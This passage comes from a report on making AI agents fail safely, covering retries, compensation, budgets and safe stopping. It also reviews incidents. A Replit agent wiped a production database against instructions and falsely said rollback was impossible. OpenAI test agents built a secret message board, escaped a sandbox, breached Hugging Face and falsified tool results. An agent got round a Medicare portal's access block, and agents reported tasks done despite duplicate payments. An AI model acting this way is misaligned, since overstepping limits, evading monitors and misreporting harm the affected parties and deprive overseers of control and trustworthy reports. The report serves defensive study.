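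The harness also needs a rule for deciding when two requests are for the same payment. Matching on the invoice number works in this example, but it would block the second of two equal instalments on the same invoice. Zheng, Yang and colleagues propose that a model compare each new request with the log. If the payee and amount match, the system returns the recorded response. If the payee differs, it blocks the payment unless the request is explicitly marked as a new action. They had not yet built or tested this design, and the model could misjudge a request.

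If the bank does not accept keys, the log can show only that the outcome is unknown. The harness should then hold the payment until a person has checked the account.

### Undoing effects outside the agent

Once the supplier has received the money twice, it can refund the second payment. A refund is a compensating action, a new action that offsets the effect of an earlier one. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) builds on sagas, an older method that breaks a long job into small steps and pairs each with an operation that can undo it. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but cannot get a rental car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

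To undo a step, the system needs to know exactly what the step did, so *SagaLLM* (2025) saves each step's inputs and outputs. RAC's developers object that SagaLLM still relies on a language model to find the inputs for the compensating calls, and that the model is more likely to make mistakes when its context is full of retries. Such a mistake can cause a new failure. For example, if the agent has the original payment refunded as well as the duplicate, the invoice is unpaid again.

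Even a correct refund may not repair everything, because another of the company's payments may bounce while the $1,200 is missing. Li therefore still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that developers decide in advance whether the system can compensate for each kind of action fully, partly or not at all. Actions it cannot compensate for would need explicit authorisation. *Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate authorisation for the compensating action, which makes sense because such an action can have consequences of its own. A refund, for example, is also a payment.

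Compensation cannot bring back deleted data unless a copy exists. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave six small models tasks in nine database systems with mostly default settings. On Apache Cassandra, which saves a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table, none of the 432 trials ended in permanent loss of protected data, compared with 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. In more than half of the trials with losses across all the systems, only a backup copy was lost. The researchers had also cleared a MySQL log that might otherwise have helped recover data.

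Kaya and colleagues also ran scripted mistakes on four database systems. The vendors' minimum backup setups undid every loss of protected rows. But on MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created remained after the restore.

It can also be difficult to find everything that needs to be undone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, recommends linking each outside effect to the records that justified it. If one of those records turns out to be false, someone can look up the payments and messages that depended on it. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any way to roll back changes.

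### Handing over to a person

A person can call the bank or make a decision the agent has no authority to make. In Li's experiments, agents could ask a simulated operator, who checked what had really happened and answered after 15 simulated minutes.

In some runs, a request that seemed to fail had taken effect or later did. When the strongest models could not look up the result in these runs, they asked the operator in 87% and duplicated the action in 13%. When they could look it up, they usually relied on the lookup, and they duplicated the action in 28% to 31%. The lookup often could not show requests still in progress, so the models could wrongly conclude that retrying was safe.

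A safeguard in the harness had a similar effect on GPT-6 Sol. The harness notified the model that the safeguard would check before any identical retry. When a request was still in progress, the model asked for help in 3% of runs, down from 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

A person also has to know something may be wrong before they can help. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, and in 80% they also did not list any action as uncertain. The payment log would be a better basis for a handover than the agent's report, because it shows which payments the harness sent and which the bank has not confirmed.

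### Limits that reset with each run

A company can limit the damage by requiring approval once an agent reaches a set amount of spending or number of actions. This protects much less if the count resets with every run. Suppose an agent may spend $100 per run without approval and a new run starts every hour. The agent can then spend $16,800 a week without breaking the rule. A weekly budget of $500, stored outside the agent and shared by all its runs, would stop the agent at that amount.

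Safeguards that work most of the time have the same problem, because their failures add up over runs just as errors do over steps. If a safeguard fails independently in 5% of runs, the chance of at least one failure exceeds one half after 14 runs, as Wu, Jia and colleagues point out in *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026). After 100 runs it is over 99%. Real failures may not be independent, since the same kind of task may defeat the safeguard every time. The expected number of failures in 100 runs is five whether or not they are independent.

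Wu, Jia and colleagues developed LoopHarness, which carries budgets and evidence of risk from one iteration of an unattended loop to the next. They prove that the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions stays below a fixed limit however long the loop runs. A simple rule enforces part of this limit without relying on a model.

The proof assumes that every irreversible action passes through the system, and that a reviewing model has some minimum chance of catching violations the rule cannot recognise. The proof limits the number of actions but not their size, so a single permitted payment could still do great harm. In the developers' tests, attacks that exploited information carried between iterations succeeded 0.1% of the time against the system, compared with 88% to 98% against the other defences.

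### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping is the right outcome when the agent has lost its authority or no safe route remains, as Ma and colleagues argue. Stopping is also often right when an agent cannot tell whether a request has worked. In 84 of Li's runs, a request was still in progress and the agent never resent it. Almost none of these runs had a duplicate.

A limit can also stop the agent partway through a change. Suppose it is moving a million customer records from an old database table to a new one and deletes each old record after copying it. If it stops after 600,000 records, those are only in the new table and the other 400,000 are only in the old one, so an application that uses just one of the tables cannot find all the customers.

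The agent can do the same job in ways that make stopping safer:

- **Use a transaction.** The database then applies a group of changes completely or not at all, so an interrupted job leaves the old data in place. Database systems differ in whether this also covers changes to the structure of a table.
- **Copy in batches and delete last.** For a job too large for one transaction, the agent can record each finished batch and keep the old table in use until it has checked the new one. If it stops after 600,000 records, customers notice nothing and the next run continues from there. It must also copy any changes that customers make in the meantime.
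- **Save some steps for cleaning up.** If the limit is 40 steps and cleaning up takes five, the harness should allow no new work after step 35.

The harness should also keep its own record of what the agent has finished, because the agent may stop before writing one. In experiments by Kaya and colleagues, agents left no usable account in at least 20% of the trials in which they caused damage, mostly because they ran out of turns before reporting.

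Waiting for a safe stopping point makes sense only if the current work is not causing harm. If an agent is deleting the wrong records, the harness should stop it at once, even if that leaves the job half done.

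## How real incidents were noticed and contained

Most of the failed runs described so far took place in test environments that researchers could reset. In the incidents below, agents entered or changed systems that other people depended on, so somebody had to notice the failure and repair it without a reset.

### A deleted production database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the production database, which held live records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

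Lemkin was supervising the agent through a chat, but the freeze existed only as text in that chat. The software did not require his approval before the agent changed the live database. Lemkin discovered the loss himself and made it public. When he asked about recovery, the agent responded that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. He tried one anyway and recovered the data.

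The false statement about the rollback could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on recoverable data. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced separate databases for development and production, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. Separate databases protect live data even if the agent ignores its instructions.

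### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, and had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents therefore ran as autonomous loops, supervised only by network restrictions and security tools that monitored the infrastructure for signs of intrusion. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

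All the agents could fetch software packages from a shared server. They began to leave one another messages on it and, after finding flaws in it, used it to reach the internet. OpenAI had several warnings before the breach:

- **Around 26 May:** an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
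- **5 July:** responders investigated after the agents' activity had crashed the server. They found that agents had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

On 27 June, responders had evidence of a problem and the means to stop it, but they misjudged its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warnings. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

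OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), 47 hours after it came online.

The rebuild had fixed some of the server's flaws but left the agents with the same reason to attack it. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and 198 of them have not been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. During the weeks when agents could use the earlier message board, OpenAI had also trained the research model that later led the attack. In some training tasks, the model had earned rewards for probing systems it was not supposed to touch.

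### Who stopped the breach

The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on Saturday 11 July by exploiting flaws in its software and using credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets and copied four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of running code on one worker, they had administrator access to several groups of machines.

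Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. The company cut off the agents on Monday 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts their last action at 14:14 UTC that day, about 46 hours after they first ran a command on the company's servers. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

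The cut-off may not have been the only reason the attack ended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of the agents' runs had ended at about the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. The runs of all the central coordinators it had identified were among them, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply.

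On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led to an investigation. On 20 July, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack.

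OpenAI then stopped the active ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that all workloads of the research model's family were shut down, but it found and stopped another version on 29 July.

Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and closed the flaws that had let the agents in. It found no tampering with its public models or datasets. But it could not undo the copying of private data, some of which the agents had posted in public datasets.

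OpenAI's own cleanup also had to deal with material the agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code from the earlier attacks in the package server's storage and used them to regain administrator access. Removing an intruder's account is therefore not enough if later agents can find what they need to create a new one.

While investigating the attack, Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with other companies' commercial language models, but the models' safety measures blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days.

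### An unnoticed breach in Australia

The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to review its older runs and find another breach that had gone unnoticed. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal agent without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. A website with statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, blocked its access to some information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent got around this restriction and accessed non-public files.

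Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI told the agency that runs the site that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted data or kept access to the server. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

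Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach while it was happening, so no supervisor stopped the agent. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it on 11 August. The company emailed the agency on 10 September, using an address meant for security tips from the public, and the email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

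The delay mattered even though the agent had done little damage, because the flaw was still there when the agency checked in September and someone else could have used it in the meantime. For the last month before the email, OpenAI knew about the flaw and the agency did not. By contrast, OpenAI told the maker of its package server about a flaw within a day of finding the administrator-level compromise in July.

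Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay. He also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government later asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI is now reviewing tests back to November 2025 for other breaches.

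### Six delays compared

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had an incident involving 122 runs. An agent submitted malicious code to an outside software project, and a maintainer, who helps decide which changes the project accepts, rejected it. The maintainer acted as an approval gate but worked for the project at risk, not the organisation running the agent.

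The table counts the Hugging Face attack twice because the two companies discovered it at different times.

| Incident | Who noticed | Time until they noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database, July 2025 | The user | Unclear | The user restored the data |
| OpenAI's package server, 26 June 2026 | OpenAI's security tool | 1 day | OpenAI took the server offline 8 days later |
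| Hugging Face, 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face | About 2 days at most | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |
| The same attack, as seen by OpenAI | OpenAI | 9 days | OpenAI began containment the same day |
| Medicare website, 18 June 2026 | OpenAI | 54 days | OpenAI told the agency 30 days later |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | An outside maintainer | Before the project accepted the code | The maintainer rejected it |

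Unlike Hugging Face, OpenAI had records of the agents' reasoning, but it took a week longer to connect its agents to the attack. OpenAI says its current monitor of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and harness used in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. In early experiments, its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined.

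OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and nobody did on 27 June. OpenAI's new procedure addresses that problem more directly. When a severe alert arrives, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

### Mistaken and unauthorised actions

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misunderstands the facts or its instructions, for example by taking a live database for a test copy. An agent can also knowingly exceed a limit to reach its goal. Both can cause the same damage, and a list of the agent's actions may not be enough to tell them apart.

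At first, the Hugging Face attack looked more like a mistake than a deliberate act. In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The company had a detailed log of the agents' actions but not of their reasoning.

METR's researchers later analysed about 1,300 records that included the agents' reasoning. They found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help other agents with the test. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

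The agents also misunderstood the test. They could already produce the code that counted as proof of success, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to fool. Correcting their false belief might have removed the motive for this deliberate breach without making them respect the limit.

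The Replit case is harder to classify because the public account does not show whether the agent knowingly ignored an explicit instruction to freeze changes or broke it without understanding that the command would erase live data. The Medicare case is clearer because the agent was refused and then looked for a way around the refusal.

Which check is likely to work depends on the cause of the failure. A refusal can correct an agent that is mistaken about its permissions, but an agent determined to finish its task may treat the same refusal as an obstacle. Such an agent needs limits it cannot change, and a person to investigate when it tests them. A monitor that flags attempts to evade controls could miss an ordinary database command from an agent with valid access. Separate databases and a working backup reduce the damage in either case.

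Agents that try to get around a check may also interfere with the evidence. METR found at least 96 records in which agents had falsified the results of tool calls. These cases were small tests, but more sophisticated ones would have been harder to find. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs read by its graders or monitors, whereas METR found altered results in the records that OpenAI gave it. The two findings may concern different logs. Either way, a monitor is safer if the agent cannot change the records the monitor reads.

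A monitor that judges each run separately can also miss cooperation between runs. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. Their runs could look like ordinary failures unless someone also checked what they had sent to other agents.

### What published incidents leave out

These cases cannot show how often agents fail. If $N$ incidents occur, people notice a share $d$ of them and publish a share $p$ of those they notice, the public sees

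$$K=N\,d\,p.$$

Researchers cannot work out how many incidents occurred from the number published unless they know what share were noticed and published. Five published incidents could come from ten, if people noticed half and published all of those, or from 5,000, if people noticed one in 100 and published one in ten of those. Searching old runs does not establish the total unless researchers know how many incidents the search misses. METR's automated search for falsified tool results missed some cases that the researchers had already found.

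The delays in the table are probably shorter than those across all incidents, because the table leaves out undiscovered breaches. The Medicare breach could still be unknown if the Hugging Face attack had not prompted a review. But published incidents can also make supervision look worse than it is. A developer who refuses a dangerous command at an approval gate rarely has a reason to report it publicly, so human approval may prevent many failures that never become public.

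The investigations also do not settle which safeguards would have worked. METR had argued in July that an independent inquiry should establish which safeguards were active and, according to The Decoder, whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. But the agreed scope of its Hugging Face investigation, which took six days on OpenAI's premises, excluded the safeguards, the training that led to the behaviour and OpenAI's response. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the records. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

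## Which designs fail more safely

Researchers can count every run in an experiment, which they cannot do with a collection of published incidents. But in most experiments on agents, they report only how often the agents succeed. To compare designs, they also need to measure how the agents fail.

### The honest-failure share

In tests with known answers, a run that does not succeed ends in either an honest failure or a fabrication. If $H$ is the number of honest failures and $F$ the number of fabrications, the honest-failure share is

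$$h=\frac{H}{H+F}.$$

Kaynar and colleagues do not report this share, but it can be calculated from their results. DeepSeek-V4 failed honestly in 26.9% of the runs with a planned fault and fabricated in 5.5%, so its share is 26.9/32.4, or about 83%. The last column of the table gives a second measure, the proportion of stated answers that were false.

| Agents and setup | Correct runs | Honest-failure share | Stated answers that were false |
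|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 83% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 49% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 72% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 68% | 58% |
| All four, no Monitor | 45.6% | 68% | 28% |
| All four, with a request for honesty | 44.9% | 75% | 23% |
| All four, with the Monitor | 56.3% | 75% | 16% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded far more often than the two Llama models but had a lower honest-failure share, so a higher success rate does not necessarily mean safer failures.

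This does not make the Llama models safer to use. Haiku and the larger Llama fabricated answers about equally often, but the Llama gave fewer correct ones, so a larger share of its answers were false. An agent that refused every task would have a perfect honest-failure share but be useless, so the share needs to be read alongside the success rate.

The same applies to supervision. Asking for honesty in the prompt raised the share from 68% to 75%, as much as the Monitor did, but only the Monitor also made failures less common.

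The measure also omits lasting damage. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file and then truthfully reports that it could not finish counts as an honest failure. If it deletes the file and completes the task, the measure excludes the run. Kaynar and colleagues also count a run with no answer as an honest failure, although the user may think the agent is still working. To measure safe degradation fully, researchers would have to count false claims, unauthorised actions and lasting damage in every run, successful or not. None of the comparisons below counts all three.

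### Faults taken from public incident reports

Kaynar and colleagues chose which faults to inject. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) instead based theirs on problems developers had reported. They collected discussions from 1,774 public projects that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. GPT-4o sorted 57,240 of these discussions by what had gone wrong, if anything, and whether the problem persisted. Two researchers labelled a sample of 117 by hand, with high agreement.

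The researchers built an injector that reproduces each kind of fault in proportion to how often it appeared in the reports. For example, 9,075 of the 13,824 usable reports described an explicit error that persisted, so the injector picks that fault 65.6% of the time. Across all the faults, 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or invalid content, and 10% were delays or missing responses. About 91% of all the faults were permanent.

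This mix probably understates quiet and temporary faults, because people are more likely to report problems they can see and reproduce. Iannillo and colleagues therefore describe it as a stress test. It also leaves out truncated results, which led to the most fabrication in Kaynar and colleagues' experiments.

The study tested the 20-billion- and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on 25 tasks. Each model ran in three agent frameworks, ready-made software that determines, among other things, how the agent plans and what the model sees after an error. Every combination of task, model and framework ran three times under each of three conditions: without the fault injector, with the injector in place but changing nothing, and with the injector introducing faults. The total was 1,350 runs.

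Faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 on a 0-to-10 scale, as graded by a judge model. Agents still finished 88% to 97% of the faulted runs, depending on the framework and model. On tasks they finished both with and without faults, the score fell by 57%, so most of the loss came from worse answers, not crashes or timeouts.

The score does not show whether those worse answers mentioned the problem. The judge could also reward an answer that no tool supported. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and received 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task.

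### Why the framework result is only suggestive

Iannillo and colleagues conclude that the framework appears to matter more than model size. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one (p = 0.96). However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect in either direction, and both models come from the same family.

Among the frameworks, agents built with LangChain lost the least when faults occurred, at 4.26 points. The other two lost more:

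| Framework | Further loss compared with LangChain | 95% confidence interval | Faults met per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | | | 2.3 |
| Plan-and-execute loop from MCP-Bench | 0.93 points | 0.01 to 1.86 | 8.6 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.84 points | −0.08 to 1.77 | 1.8 |

The first interval barely excludes zero and the second includes it, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The plan-and-execute loop encountered almost four times as many faults as LangChain because it made more tool calls, so it may have lost more points even if it handled each fault equally well. The number of faults cannot explain the larger loss with the OpenAI framework, which encountered the fewest, but that loss was not statistically significant.

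The study also did not directly test whether the framework matters more than size. Its evidence for one effect is weak and its estimate of the other is inconclusive, so the results do not show which effect is larger.

A comparison can have this problem even when every design faces the same fault. He and colleagues found that after the same injected fault, an agent could see contrary evidence in some runs but not in others, because the agent chooses what to look up next. Researchers who compare two designs therefore need to report what each agent saw as well as the fault they injected.

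### Self-review under stress

ReAct is an agent design without an outside check, in which the model reasons about what to do, acts, observes the result and repeats. Reflexion adds a step in which the agent reviews its own failures before continuing. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) compared the two on 20 simulated tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping.

When Gupta reworded the requests and added distracting details, ReAct's success rate with Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 97.5% to 90.0%, and Reflexion's fell from 96.3% to 86.3%. When tools failed, ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67.3%). Reflexion also made 1.8 extra tool calls per fault, compared with 1.2 for ReAct.

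These numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference in recovery, which has a standard 95% confidence interval of about −3 to +31 percentage points. The paper also reports the same drops, 7.5 and 10 points, for both reworded requests and tool faults, so it is unclear which caused them. Gupta tested only Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both much weaker than current models.

The comparison is therefore weak evidence that self-review makes agents less reliable, but it gives no reason to expect self-review to make them safer. An agent that rereads its own work gains no new information about a wrong result.

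### The same tasks with and without human help

Several studies have compared agents working alone and with a helper on the same tasks. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that shows the agent's next action for up to five seconds, then carries it out unless the user objects. The user can take over at any point and later hand control back. On 27 web tasks, an agent using GPT-4o succeeded 48% of the time alone and 95% of the time with a person, who performed an average of 1.1 of the 7.5 steps per task. People working without the agent succeeded 89% of the time and needed an average of 9.9 steps.

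The step count understates the effort, because the person also has to watch the actions they don't change. The users were three of the researchers, who knew the system far better than most people would. They also did the tasks in both settings, so doing them in one may have shown them where the agent was likely to fail in the other.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) reports a similar comparison for the web-browsing agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later studied with real users. A language model played the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants. In one version, this simulated user could see a human-written plan for the task, and success rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. The agent asked it for help in only 10% of tasks, although it also commented on the agent's plans. In 18% of tasks, the simulated user gave the final answer because the agent had not, and those answers could account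 for most of the gain.

*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of work. It tested five models on 397 tasks, first alone and then in an equal partnership with a simulated user. The partnership raised the success rate by 8.4 percentage points on average. With the user, GPT-4.1 completed 28% of the tasks it had failed alone, but Llama 3.1 8B completed only 0.5%, because it could rarely use the help. On airline tasks, GPT-4.1 did slightly worse with the user, completing three out of 31 instead of five.

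In the customer-service tasks, the user holds information that the agent needs, so an agent working alone may fail because it lacks that information rather than because it lacks supervision. The coding and research tasks give a fairer comparison because the agent receives the full assignment at the start.

*ProSoftArena* (2026) tests agents in professional software. In Visual Studio Code, a code editor, the success rate with Qwen2.5-VL as the agent rose from 6.7% to 66.7% on one level of tasks when a person could take over.

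| Study and agent | Success alone | Success with help | Helper and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ou and colleagues, GPT-4o | 48% | 95% | A person; 0.7 interventions and 1.1 steps per task |
| Ou and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 81% | A person; 1.2 interventions and 4.2 steps per task |
| *Magentic-UI*, GPT-4o | 30.3% | 51.9% | An informed simulated user; asked in 10% of tasks |
| *Magentic-UI*, GPT-4o | 30.3% | 42.6% | A stronger model as user; asked in 4.3% of tasks |
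| Wu, Huang and colleagues, GPT-4.1, coding | 39.1% | 52.2% | A simulated user; 32% of steps |
| Wu, Huang and colleagues, GPT-4.1, research | 13.3% | 66.7% | A simulated user; 20% of steps |
| *ProSoftArena*, Qwen2.5-VL | 6.7% | 66.7% | A person who could take over |

The gains can't be meaningfully averaged because they come from different kinds of help. In some rows the helper corrected mistakes, and in others it supplied missing facts or the answer itself. Simulated users also don't get tired or bored, unlike real ones.

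Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. They also report that communication errors occurred in 65% of the sessions with real users in *Collaborative Gym* (2024), an environment for testing people and agents on shared tasks. Collaboration still improved results there with both real and simulated users.

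*Collaborative Gym* also hints that unsupervised agents rarely end without a result but often deliver work that falls short. Across three kinds of task, an autonomous agent using GPT-4-turbo delivered a result in 94% to 100% of runs, but its average scores were only 0.43 to 0.62 out of 1. These studies show that help raises success, but none reports an honest-failure share for supervised and unsupervised runs, so they don't show whether the remaining failures are safer.

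### When help works, and what approval adds

Human help works best when the supervisor can step in without being asked. In *ProSoftArena*, agents gained little when they had to request help, because they rarely did so. A supervisor who waits for a request will miss cases where the agent does not detect that it is failing.

A harness can instead call for help after a set number of failures. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) tested this with an agent in a crafting game. On a simple task, making a wooden sword, the agent always succeeded even when it was allowed five failures before consulting an expert. On a longer task, making a stone pickaxe, success fell sharply when the limit was above three. Raising the limit reduced the demand on the expert's time, but most of the reduction came from the first few failures allowed. This supports a low limit for long tasks, although an agent that has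 accepted wrong data without noticing may never reach it.

Too much help can also do harm. Wu, Huang and colleagues tried a version in which the simulated user offered information at a fixed point without waiting for a question. GPT-4.1 then solved 27 coding and research tasks that it had failed in the equal partnership, but failed 13 that it had solved there. In the failures the researchers examined, the information came too early or distracted the agent.

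They also compared different kinds of help. In 35 tasks with actions that required permission, a user who could only approve or refuse actions prevented every unauthorised one. When the user could only answer questions, 51% of these tasks had no unauthorised actions, compared with 54% when the user could only comment on the agent's work. But on the other five types of task, approval alone was never the most useful kind of help. It rescued between 11% and 33% of the tasks that the agent had failed without help.

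The perfect result for approval depends on how Wu, Huang and colleagues define safety. They count a task as safe if no protected action runs without permission, even if the user approves a harmful one. Their result shows that a gate can force the agent to ask, but not that a person will give the right answer. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which is better evidence of how people respond.

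### Six designs compared

A developer can also restrict the agent to a fixed workflow, in which ordinary code sets the order of the steps and the model fills in the details. There is little direct evidence about how such workflows fail. The closest is *CAX-Agent* (2026), which tested recovery methods for engineering-simulation scripts. Agents completed 69% of runs with no recovery, 77% with fixed repair rules and 93% when a model chose the repair. Human raters found no reliable difference in quality between fixed rules and no recovery. Fixed rules are more predictable than a model, but they repaired much less in this test.

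Workflows can also need regular human help. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of the software company Zafin's own system, reports an average of 2.9 human interventions per request and a median of two. It does not compare these figures with unsupervised runs.

*Wink* (2026) tested an automated monitor in a live trial with software engineers, some of whom worked without it. With the monitor, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% without it, and engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session. Both differences were statistically significant but small. The trial did not measure whether the agents made fewer false claims or did less damage.

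The table combines this evidence with the results on monitors, reviewers and teams of agents from earlier sections.

| Design | Errors it stops | Errors it passes | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | Skipped steps and actions outside the set route | Wrong data in the expected format; cases that the designer did not foresee | Design work, and human help with unusual cases | Weak: one test of repair rules and one company's case study |
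| Approval of every action | Visibly wrong actions, if the reviewer is paying attention | False results from harmless actions; dangerous requests that a tired reviewer approves | One decision per action | Fairly strong, and unfavourable: a test of attention with 1,053 people |
| Approval of irreversible actions | Wrong payments, deletions and messages before they take effect | Reversible steps that prepare harm; actions with the wrong label; false answers | A few decisions per run | Weak: no direct comparison with approval of every action |
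| Model monitor | Values that match no tool result; many dangerous commands | Truncated data; harmful actions that appear authorised | Extra model calls and false alarms | Strongest for false answers: the same tasks and faults with and without it |
| Unsupervised loop | Some errors that tools report openly | Quiet faults, false premises and unauthorised actions | No human time during the run, but possibly expensive repairs | Strong: the baseline in many fault experiments |
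| Several agents | Mistakes that another agent's independent information contradicts | Errors in shared input or in the task itself | More model calls, and more messages that can go wrong | Mixed: experiments with planted errors in small models |

A monitor can add substantial computation. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, the monitor made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run to review the agent's steps, while the agent took 11 steps.

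Whether an irreversible action needs approval depends on how the developer labels it. In *Magentic-UI*, developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The software asks the user to approve every "always" action, such as uploading a file, and a model decides which "maybe" actions, such as clicking a button, also need approval. Six of the 12 people who tried it thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Asking about such actions uses up attention that the user may need when approving the payment.

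A system should combine several of these designs because they miss different errors. Suppose an agent adds up a supplier's invoices and pays the total. If it reads only half of the invoices, the total still looks plausible, so a person approving the payment would probably let it through, as would the monitor that Kaynar and colleagues tested. A fixed step that compares the number of rows read with the number in the database would catch the error. That step would not catch a payment of the right amount to the wrong account, but the person approving it might.

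### Whether supervised agents get easier tasks

Supervised agents may appear more reliable just because people give them easier or shorter tasks. Suppose every agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and supervision makes no difference. If 80% of the supervised tasks are easy but only 20% of the unsupervised ones are, the overall success rates are

$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.5=82\%,\qquad 0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.5=58\%.$$

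Supervision then seems to add 24 percentage points although it does nothing.

Data from real use can be biased because supervised and unsupervised tasks may differ in difficulty or danger. In Anthropic's study of its customers' software, people appeared to be involved more often in simple tasks than in complex ones, so a direct comparison of supervised and unsupervised calls would favour supervision. The comparison could instead be biased against supervision where people choose to supervise the work they consider most dangerous.

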